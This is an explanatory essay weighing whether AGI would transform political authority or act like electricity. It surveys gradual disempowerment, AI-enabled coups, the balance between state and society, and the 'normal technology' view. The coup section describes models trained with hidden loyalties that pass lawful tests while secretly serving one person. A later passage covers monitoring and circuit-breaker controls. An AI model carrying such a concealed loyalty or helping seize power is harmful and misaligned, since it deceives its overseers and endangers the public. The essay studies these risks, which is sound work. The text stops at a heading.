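# Is AGI a transformation of political authority or a general-purpose technology like earlier ones?

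## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Writers who take the prospect seriously disagree about how it would affect government. Some expect that once rulers can use machines as clerks, analysts and soldiers, they will stop needing people in those posts, and those people will lose the influence over government that being needed gave them. Others expect effects closer to those of electricity, with decades of upheaval in workplaces and homes while governments continue to tax, legislate and lose elections much as they do now.

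The structural view is that AGI will change who rules. The normal technology view, which compares AI to electricity, takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. The institutional view is that AI is a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, and not a developing agent. The journalist Thompson (2026) argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are fundamentally about how normal AI is. That seems right, but the sides often use the same words to mean different things.

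### What counts as AGI

The definition above leaves several choices open. "Most" could mean just over half of all cognitive tasks or nearly all of them. "Skilled" could mean a competent employee or the best specialist alive. Writers also differ on whether to define advanced AI by what a system can do or by the work it takes over. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) instead defined "transformative AI" as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. Many narrow programs could together meet that threshold without any of them being general.

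Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that "AGI" and "human-level AI" are poorly defined and may not identify what matters most for society. A system could have very large effects while remaining worse than people at many things. Their criticism is fair, and it applies with some force to politics. Suppose a program drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer, but clients, courts and insurers still insist on a lawyer's signature. The program has matched the lawyer's ability without replacing her, so she keeps her income and whatever influence goes with it. Arguments about political power mostly depend on replacement, because a ruler stops needing clerks when machines do the clerks' work, which may be long after machines are able to do it.

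### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Many parts of the economy use such a technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity meets all three criteria. It lit streets, drove factory machinery and ran household appliances. Generators and motors became cheaper and better over decades, and engineers used electricity to make products that had been impossible before, such as the telephone.

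The last of the marks explains why such technologies tend to disappoint at first. A firm that buys electric motors gains little until somebody works out how to arrange a factory around them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that large productivity gains often come only after many complementary innovations of this kind. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology together with the changes that firms, households and governments make to use it.

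The three marks concern production and use, not who will govern. A technology can therefore be general-purpose and also change political authority, although the question is usually posed as a choice between the two. Most people on every side could accept that AI is, or is becoming, a general-purpose technology. They disagree about whether it will change political rule more than electricity did.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

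Suppose the tax office demands £4,000 from a shopkeeper. It has power over her if it can take the money without her agreement, by emptying her bank account or sending bailiffs. It has authority if she and the people around her accept its right to make the demand binding. She may think the sum absurd and pay it anyway, because she accepts that tax bills have to be paid. A gang that demanded the same sum with a comparable threat would have power over her but no authority.

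Legitimacy concerns the grounds of that right. Here, the grounds are that an elected parliament passed the tax, her competitors pay it under the same rules, and she can appeal to a court. Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses that are easy to confuse: sometimes they mean that people believe the grounds are good, and sometimes that the grounds are in fact good. A skilled propagandist can persuade more people that a government is legitimate without improving those grounds.

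If software calculates a tax bill, authority has not moved as long as an official answers for the result and a court can overturn it. But if officials can no longer check the calculations, and judges approve them because nobody else can check them either, whoever controls the software shares in the decision, even though the tax office still issues the bill. A company might also have considerable power over the tax office because it could switch off a system the office cannot work without, even though nobody accepts that the company has any right to set taxes. Capability alone therefore cannot show that political authority has changed hands. Showing that requires looking at who can give orders, who can refuse them, and whose orders people accept.

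### A test for structural transformation

A structural transformation here means a change in political rule, not only in what a society produces. The test is whether the technology changes whom rulers depend on and whether it changes who can make and enforce binding decisions.

Rulers depend on people to earn the income that governments tax, staff the offices, police the streets and fight the wars, and anyone who does these things can threaten to stop. If the tax office replaces half its clerks with software while the government still lives off the wages of millions of citizens, under laws that their representatives pass, the office becomes cheaper to run but the test is not met. Both parts of the test are met if most revenue comes from the owners of a few data centres, machines do the collecting and the policing, and those owners and a handful of ministers decide the law between them, even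 if elections continue. A change in only one part would be a partial transformation, and there is no reason to expect the two always to change together.

The test leaves open whether a change is good. It also differs from a measure of size, and for size Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer a useful scale. What they require of any transformative technology is "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Removing electricity today, for instance, would very likely kill enormous numbers of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. They then distinguish three grades:

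- Narrowly transformative AI would bring irreversible change to one important domain. Their comparison is nuclear weapons, which altered warfare and relations between great powers without being of much general use in the economy.
- Transformative AI would do so across most of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, after which the old patterns of population, wealth and war-making capacity no longer held.

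A system's grade does not determine whether it will cause a structural transformation. A narrow military system that let a president do without soldiers would rank low on the scale, but it might matter more to political authority than a machine that doubled everyone's income.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who helped found the field of AI governance, divides the harms AI might cause into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, such as a criminal using it to break into a hospital's computers. An accident is unintended harm that the developers could in principle have foreseen. Structural risks are those for which it is hard to find anyone to blame. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without negligence or malice by any one engineer or driver. A company can fix a faulty product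 and a court can punish a criminal, but neither can do much about a competition in which everyone behaves sensibly and the result is bad.

Structural risk is a way that harm comes about, which is different from structural transformation. An AI-assisted coup, for example, would be misuse rather than structural risk, yet it could transform who rules overnight. But the two often occur together. While describing AI as a general-purpose technology, Dafoe observed that even fairly mundane AI could lower labour's share of income and make surveillance and repression cheaper. So someone can accept the comparison with electricity and still worry about AI's effect on political authority.

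### What "should be treated as" means

The claim that AGI "should be treated as" a transformation of political authority, or as one more general-purpose technology, combines three questions: what AI is now, what it will become, and which assumption is the better guide for a government that does not know which is true.

These questions call for different evidence. Surveys of firms and tests of current models help show what AI is now. Judgments about what it will become rely on forecasts, models and historical comparisons, which are less reliable. The choice of a guide for policy also depends on how much harm would follow from being wrong in each direction. A homeowner who thinks a fire unlikely buys insurance anyway, and an official who thinks a structural transformation unlikely could reasonably prepare for one. But preparation can do harm too. A government that lets only a few companies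 build powerful AI, because it fears what others would do with it, will have concentrated power needlessly if the danger turns out to be modest. If it waits for proof, the people who could have objected may no longer have much to bargain with. So a person could consistently answer "an ordinary technology so far", "I don't know" and "prepare for more" to the three questions. Much of the disagreement comes from people mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

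The word "normal" also causes misunderstanding. Thompson points out that Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim that AI was unimportant, and they have since explained that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. Investment bubbles, powerful monopolies, lost occupations and arms races all have precedents in the history of technology. Someone who expects all of these from AI can still hold the normal technology view if they also expect human-controlled institutions to cope with them. On the scale above, electricity is already in the middle grade. Evidence that AI is having large effects therefore does not by itself favour the structural view.

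### AI systems in late 2026

By late November 2026 the best systems could finish some very long tasks when a computer could check the result, but did worse when a person had to judge it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its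 staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of its two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Two newer models came out in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and claimed, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that it had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried both models and four others on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

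People draw very different conclusions from this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, spoke of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, describes that timeline as an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and concluded that systems manage far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts suggest, and that the gap is widening. His objection has some weight, because benchmarks that a machine can mark favour tidy tasks. But it does not refute the trend, since OpenAI's own figures on real research are also rising quickly. METR's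 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up the company's progress, but outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

AGI had therefore not arrived by the stricter definitions. A time horizon measures hours of work, not how much a government depends on its people. A government could use a week's worth of machine labour at a time and still need its taxpayers, soldiers and voters.

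### Where the positions part

The structural, normal technology and institutional views lead to different expectations on seven points.

- Whether earlier technologies ever changed who ruled, and if so, whether AI resembles those cases or the many inventions that left rulers where they were.
- Whether people would keep their hold on government once it could do without their work. Votes, courts and property might be enough, or they might rest on that work in the end.
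- How fast AI will spread through firms and public offices. Laws and elections can respond to a change that takes forty years much more easily than to one that takes four.
- Whether AI will be a substitute for labour, replacing a person's work, or a complement that makes the work more valuable.
- Whether AI that does AI research would produce better AI, which then does more of the research, quickly enough to make change sudden. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.
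- Whether one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others.
- Who decides what advanced AI may do: governments that answer to voters, or the companies that build it.

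## The case that AGI would change who holds political power

The structural view starts from the expectation that AGI could replace a ruler's officials and soldiers, whereas earlier machines only made them more effective. The telegraph, for example, let a minister command a distant garrison within minutes, but its soldiers could still stall, desert or join the protesters.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the calculator to explain how AI differs from earlier technologies. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to know which sums were worth doing and what the answers meant. AI can increasingly do that part too. A weaver replaced by a machine could in principle move to work that no machine could do, but she loses that option if AI also does the new work better and more cheaply.

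This premise is a demanding forecast. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mostly uses "AGI" to mean a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though in places it assumes one that matches people at every kind of decision. Both standards concern thinking, and a program that meets them still can't make an arrest. Replacing police and soldiers also requires robots or drones that work reliably in a crowded street. At least at first, the premise is more plausible for tax officials than for riot police.

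There are three main arguments that AGI would change who holds political power. The first is that people would slowly lose influence without anyone intending it. The second is that a small group could seize power. The third is that AI could upset the balance of power between government and society, in favor of either one.

### Losing influence little by little

Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their own societies even if no AI system ever schemes against them and every system does what its owner asks. They argue that people keep large institutions working roughly in their interest partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and thought, so one that treats people badly enough stops functioning. They believe people underestimate how much this dependence protects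 them, because nobody has seen a society without it.

Firms need people both as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for more than a century. A coffee drinker earns money because somebody wants her work, and farmers, hauliers and baristas supply her coffee because they want that money. If AI does the work instead, the income goes by default to whoever owns the AI, and firms have less reason to make what she wants.

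This outcome could come about even if few firms wanted it. A company that insists on human managers would lose customers to one that doesn't, and it can't copy a good manager the way it can copy a program. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. Students who expect a machine to take over a skill have less reason to spend years learning it, which makes human workers easier to replace.

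Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live well, perhaps on government payments, but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs and stories have always needed people to repeat them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an ideology going without followers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and newspapers wrote about Sydney, their posts and articles entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the persona after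 a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small. The case shows that a pattern can persist among AI models, but it does not show that people are losing control of culture.

Their account of the state is the most relevant to political authority. Most governments fund themselves by taxing what citizens earn and produce, so they benefit from schools and laws that make citizens productive. If AI produced most output, a government could let its schools decay and still collect revenue from the companies that run the AI. They compare such a government to oil-rich states, which get their revenue from oil and tend to be less accountable to their people.

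Security forces restrain a government because their members come from the population. If a government harms that population too badly, its army may revolt or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints. They could also remove the last resort of mass protest, if the state could predict marches and prevent them.

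The law also depends on legislators to write it, judges to interpret it, and officials to use discretion in applying it. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it, and eventually what the existing law means. Elections could continue on schedule while the winners pass laws that neither they nor their voters can understand.

One objection is that these systems check one another, so voters could use the state to correct the economy. The paper responds with the example of redistribution. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments make up for lost wages, but citizens who once funded the government now depend on it for their rent, just as it needs them less. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

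The argument needs five premises.

1. AI will do most of the work for which the economy, culture and the state now need people, and do it more cheaply. This is an empirical forecast, which evidence on capabilities and wages can check as it comes in.
2. Competition will push firms and governments to replace people even where they would rather not. This is empirical too, and researchers can already look for it in hiring and procurement.
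3. Institutions serve people largely because they need them. This is an empirical claim about the causes of past events, and a hard one to isolate.
4. Votes, courts and property rights will not hold once the need has gone. This is an empirical prediction about conditions that no society has yet experienced.
5. Losing influence would be a catastrophe even for people who live comfortably. This is a value judgment, and someone who cares only about living standards could reject it.

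The argument depends most on claims 3 and 4, which are also the least secure. Kulveit and colleagues mostly cite history about why rulers granted rights, such as when a state extended the vote because it needed motivated soldiers. The reasons a ruler grants a right may differ from the reasons it survives a century later, after courts, parties and habits have developed around it.

The authors write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They expect rules that limit AI's role to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. They still think people can intervene, and they propose measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and the complexity of legislation. The lack of a plan may partly reflect how new the question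 is, since they also say the basic research needed for one has yet to be done.

### Seizing power with few helpers

In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out against a coup, and the coup soon collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that if a plotter did not need such officers, a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three ways advanced AI could make this possible.

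In the simplest case, a head of government or a general openly replaces staff and soldiers with AI systems that he has had built to obey him personally. He then gives an illegal order, and nobody in the chain of command can refuse it.

A hidden loyalty works differently, because the people who buy the system don't know about it. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave lawfully in every test while secretly serving him. An army that installed the model in its robots would expect them to obey its commanders, and would discover the loyalty only when the robots helped him carry out a coup.

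A few senior people in a company or government could plot to seize power without controlling the army at the start if they had exclusive access to the most capable AI for some months. They could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers, building up power until they were strong enough to act.

The more helpers a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will expose it or refuse to take part. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none does is about 90% with ten helpers and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand. This calculation gets the direction right but exaggerates the effect, because real conspirators do not act independently. Soldiers watch one another and often join the side they expect to win, which is how coups with thousands of participants sometimes succeed.

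Nearly all the premises of this argument are empirical. One is that AI will be able to do the work of soldiers and officials, which is again a forecast. Another is that the need for human cooperation has prevented coups, which historians can examine. A third is that someone in a position to attempt a coup would want to, which the long record of coups makes easy to believe. The argument also assumes that the plotters' AI would obey them and be better than anything their opponents have. The only value judgment is that such a seizure would be wrong, and few people would dispute it.

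Machines may not obey a plotter as reliably as this argument assumes. Developers can't yet fully predict or control how their models behave, so a plotter's machines might malfunction or report him, just as human helpers might. Developers could also deliberately build systems that refuse unlawful orders, and a military system that did so every time might protect a constitution better than frightened conscripts do. But somebody has to decide what counts as unlawful and make sure that nobody alters the system afterwards, so this protection depends on who controls the training.

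A plotter who replaces staff openly faces a further difficulty, because ministers, legislators and officers would have to approve the purchase of the machines and install them while they could still object. A plausible reply is that each purchase would have an ordinary justification. Kulveit and colleagues list several, including lower costs, less corruption and the fear of falling behind other states. A parliament could approve twenty contracts that each seemed sensible, and only later realise that together they had removed the people who would have refused to arrest its members.

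Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mostly about what could happen, and they treat the danger as avoidable. They want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Their argument is about institutions at least as much as about AI, because the same technology could lead to different political results depending on whether these measures work.

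### Upsetting the balance between state and society

Bullock and colleagues borrow their framework from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that freedom survives only where the state and society are both strong. The state has to be able to keep order, enforce contracts and provide services, and citizens have to be able to resist it through associations, courts and the press. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one too weak to protect anyone an "absent Leviathan". The corridor lies between the two, and few societies have entered it and stayed.

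The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and new technology keeps changing how they can do so. Bullock and colleagues therefore see liberal democracy as a balance that people have to keep restoring, and they believe AGI could tip it toward either side.

An overbearing state is the more familiar fear. Cheap AI could watch every camera feed continuously, whereas officers now review footage only after somebody reports a crime. Laws written for occasional enforcement could become oppressive if they were always enforced. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. Bullock and colleagues point out that police use discretion with such drivers, and that most people would find it draconian if every one of them received a penalty.

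The opposite failure could happen if individuals, companies and criminals adopted AGI faster than governments did. A state can regulate only activity it can detect, and AI could help people create thousands of false identities or financial structures too complex for inspectors to follow. Billions of software agents acting for their users could overwhelm any agency that tried to monitor them. New organisations run largely by AI might also do the work of governments better than governments do. The state's formal institutions would remain, but people would have less reason to obey the state, and it would have fewer means to compel them.

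Bullock and colleagues then follow these pressures through three parts of government, and they find gains as well as dangers in each.

AGI could reduce the discretion of individual officials. A system could do a policy analyst's job by having some copies of itself read the regulations while others check the case law, leaving a person only to accept or reject its recommendation. This could make decisions fairer. The American tax authority's automated audits fall heavily on poor claimants of one tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to handle. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish such a system when it makes a mistake, and if many agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

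AGI could also change the structure of the bureaucracy. Some offices already run on central software that decides routine cases, with few or no front-line staff. AGI could extend this arrangement to difficult cases, until one system did all the work of an agency by running as many copies of itself as it needed. Citizens might get quick and consistent decisions, but they would also be subject to whoever controlled the system. Bullock and colleagues suspect that this concentration of control is the most serious of the dangers they list. They expect very few people to make the decisions unless someone deliberately creates ways for others to take part.

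Democratic feedback is the most speculative of the three. Researchers have tested whether language models can predict how a person would vote, and Bullock and colleagues imagine a "digital twin" that represents a citizen on questions she has no time to study. If it matched her views in 99% of cases, they think she might reasonably let it act for her, and elected representatives might end up supervising the system that collects everyone's opinions. They worry that the twins could be inaccurate or manipulated, and about the dignity of citizens who no longer take part themselves. Even if each twin were 99% accurate, millions of them running on the same model could err in the same direction on the same question and decide a close vote.

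The claim that freedom depends on a balance between state and society is historical, and scholars can test it against cases. The claims that AGI would shift that balance, and that institutions would adapt too slowly without special effort, are forecasts. The preference for life inside the corridor is a value judgment. The framework is weak because almost any bad outcome can count as an exit from one side of the corridor or the other. It becomes informative only when someone predicts which side a particular society will fall towards, and explains why.

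Bullock and colleagues mostly decline to predict how AGI would change political power. They write of "enormous uncertainty" about AI's progress, and they expect its political effects to depend on things nobody can foresee, including how fast it spreads and how governments regulate the leading systems. They also compare AGI with the printing press and industrialisation, after which free societies rebuilt their institutions and survived. They think political rule could change greatly, but that institutional reform, the usual remedy, has a fair chance of working. This puts them closer to the normal technology view than the other writers here.

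### Many changes within a few years

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse doubt there will be much time for reform. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. At that pace, a parliament elected for five years would face about fifty years' worth of invention. A government that took office in 1920 would have had to deal with penicillin, nuclear weapons, computers, the contraceptive pill and the Moon landing before the next election.

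*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that technological progress would accelerate if AI could meaningfully replace human researchers. This should happen even if computing power stops growing, improvements in algorithms slow down and recursive self-improvement never begins, because research effort would grow far faster than any population of scientists could. Forethought, which published both this paper and the one on coups, estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year.

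The political danger comes from decisions that arrive in quick succession and are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse include decisions about AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons of mass destruction, and what people owe to digital minds. They also discuss mechanisms that concentrate power and others that lock in values, so that later generations can't change what an earlier one decided. Any of these would be difficult for a legislature even with a decade to study it, and the authors expect several at once.

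The growth in AI labour and AI's ability to replace researchers can both be measured. OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks suggest that AI could still only partly replace researchers in late 2026. Whether more research would lead to faster change is less certain. A thousand times as many drug designs would not make a clinical trial a thousand times shorter, and an invention has no political effect until somebody uses it. MacAskill is also uncertain about the dates. He stopped short of a prediction when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him about the paper, that he takes "quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

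This argument explains why the other ways of losing political power would be more dangerous, rather than describing a separate one. For example, a court that takes two years to stop an improper purchase of military AI offers little protection if the purchase has its effect within six months.

### A developer's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his account of these dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. He asks readers to suppose that about 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and work ten times as fast as anyone else. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

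Two of the five worries he lists bear directly on who rules. A dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might use this "country of geniuses" to dominate the world, and even a peaceful one might concentrate wealth radically. He counts companies among the possible usurpers even though he heads one. His imagined geniuses are more capable than most definitions of AGI require, so his conclusions may not apply to a system that is only as good as a skilled employee. He thinks the geniuses' lack of bodies would limit them less than people suppose, because they could operate existing robots, design new ones and direct people they never meet.

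Amodei sees models before the public does, so his opinion on the pace of AI development deserves some weight, though his opinion on how armies, courts and voters would respond deserves less. He also has a financial interest, since investors may like to hear that a company's product could transform civilisation. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* credits him with calling for transparency laws and export controls, but objects that he treats the commercial race as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him choose to take part in it. The objection is a good one, because much of the case for a political transformation assumes that competition leaves nobody a choice, and that assumption is convenient for those who compete.

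Amodei is more cautious than his imagery suggests. He says he doesn't mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood", that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines, and that regulation often backfires. He favours limited rules while evidence accumulates, and he thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found his remedies more worth reading than his warnings.

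One of Amodei's criticisms also applies to the wider case that AGI would change who holds power. He rejects the claim that advanced AI will inevitably seek power because it mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and he says people often underestimate how easily a neat story turns out to be wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a conceptual argument about high-level incentives. It claims a substantial risk rather than a certainty, which is a fair defense, but the criticism is still a reason to want evidence for each step before treating the conclusion as likely.

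### Where the arguments conflict

These writers agree that AGI threatens the existing distribution of political power, but they disagree about who would end up with it. In the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, one person or a small group would be firmly in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that eventually nobody might be, because even politicians would be approving measures they didn't understand. A successful coup needs AI that people can command reliably, whereas part of the gradual loss of human control comes from AI too fast and complicated for people to supervise. A coup could still be followed by that loss of control if the dictator became as helplessly dependent on AI as everyone else.

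A sharper conflict is over whether to fear a state that is too strong or too weak. The answer depends mainly on who gets access to capable AI. If a few companies and ministries keep it to themselves, a coup becomes easier to carry out and harder for society to resist. If anyone can run a capable system cheaply, plotters lose their advantage, but governments may struggle to enforce the law. The release of a powerful model that anyone can download should therefore make a reader less worried about a coup and more worried about a weak state.

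The weak state also meets only part of the test for a structural transformation. A government that can't enforce its laws because its citizens have better AI has lost some of its ability to make binding decisions, but it may depend on those citizens for taxes and soldiers as much as ever.

Remedies for one danger can make another worse. Sharing the best systems widely guards against coups but could leave a government powerless. This conflict is limited, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent institutions to have the systems, rather than everybody. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that privacy tools that protect citizens from surveillance also protect criminals from the police. Kulveit and colleagues add that giving voters more direct power over the state would help less if AI had already shaped what voters wanted.

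The case for transformation is therefore strongest if it is hard to avoid both of these dangers at once. A society would have to spread AI widely enough that no group could use it to seize power, while keeping enough control for its government to govern. Bullock and colleagues believe this is hard because few past societies managed a similar balance. If it is easier than they think, ordinary laws and elections might be enough to maintain that balance.

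## The case for treating AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage advanced AI with ordinary laws and elections. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that many slow steps lie between a laboratory discovery and a change in how people live, and that people control most of those steps. Their predictions describe what they regard as the median outcome, and they don't assign probabilities to them.

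The essay leaves out military AI because Narayanan and Kapoor thought its secrecy and unusual dynamics needed a separate analysis. This is a large gap for a question about political rule, since the argument almost entirely omits the possibility of a coup with robot soldiers. It works best as a reply to people like Kulveit and colleagues, who expect humans to lose influence gradually.

### Four stages between research and social change

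Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their model from an older theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank divide the process into four stages, roughly as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
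| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether a product helps professionals | Products fail too often, and failures cost money or lives |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and to learn what is safe |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation of products | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise and legislatures have to act |

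Safety requirements slowed the development of self-driving cars. These cars improve in a loop, since a better car can drive in more places and so collect the data for a better one. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a similar loop by playing against itself, and within a few hours it was better at chess than any human. It could lose any number of games without hurting anyone, but car companies had to keep each round of testing small enough to be safe, and the process took more than twenty years. They also had to satisfy regulators. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind.

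The pace of invention is also limited, though the argument depends least on this limit. AI researchers tend to cluster around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected the neural networks that today's systems use. Publishing more papers may not help. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas had more trouble gaining attention in fields that published more.

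Unreliability is the main thing holding AI products back. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its test tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a firm can safely give it those tasks. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten at everything, somebody has to check all its work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish these two cases. The team also found that, across models three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

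Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits, and adaptation is slower still because they have to change their organisations and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. The stages also delay one another. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so an AI system can learn it only by working there, after the organisation has adopted it. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason. If this is right, even the enormous growth in AI research labour that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would not produce a century of change in a decade.

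However, the evidence for these limits on how quickly AI is adopted comes mostly from businesses that are penalised for their mistakes. A taxi company can lose its licence if its cars hit people. A ruler who doesn't mind arresting the wrong protesters can install a surveillance system before it is reliable, and the people it harms may have nobody to complain to. The limits are therefore likely to be weakest under the most repressive governments.

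### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the word "intelligence" because they think it blurs the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system might draft a better budget than the finance minister, but it has no power over public spending until somebody connects it to the treasury's accounts.

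Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to doubt that anyone could stop such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make AI act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They don't trust alignment to prevent misuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster.

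Engineers already have many ways to limit a system's power. A company can give an AI system access only to the files it needs, have simpler software monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they think that person would start approving everything without checking, or the company would lose out to a less careful competitor. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competitive pressure to push people out of decisions altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on companies keeping cheaper safeguards in place despite that pressure.

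Narayanan and Kapoor also think that most comparisons between human and machine intelligence measure the wrong thing. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the right comparison is between an AI system working alone and people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the system alone would be more intelligent.

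They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where speed matters so much that a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves the computer suggests. They believe few important tasks are like this. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

### Directing and checking machines

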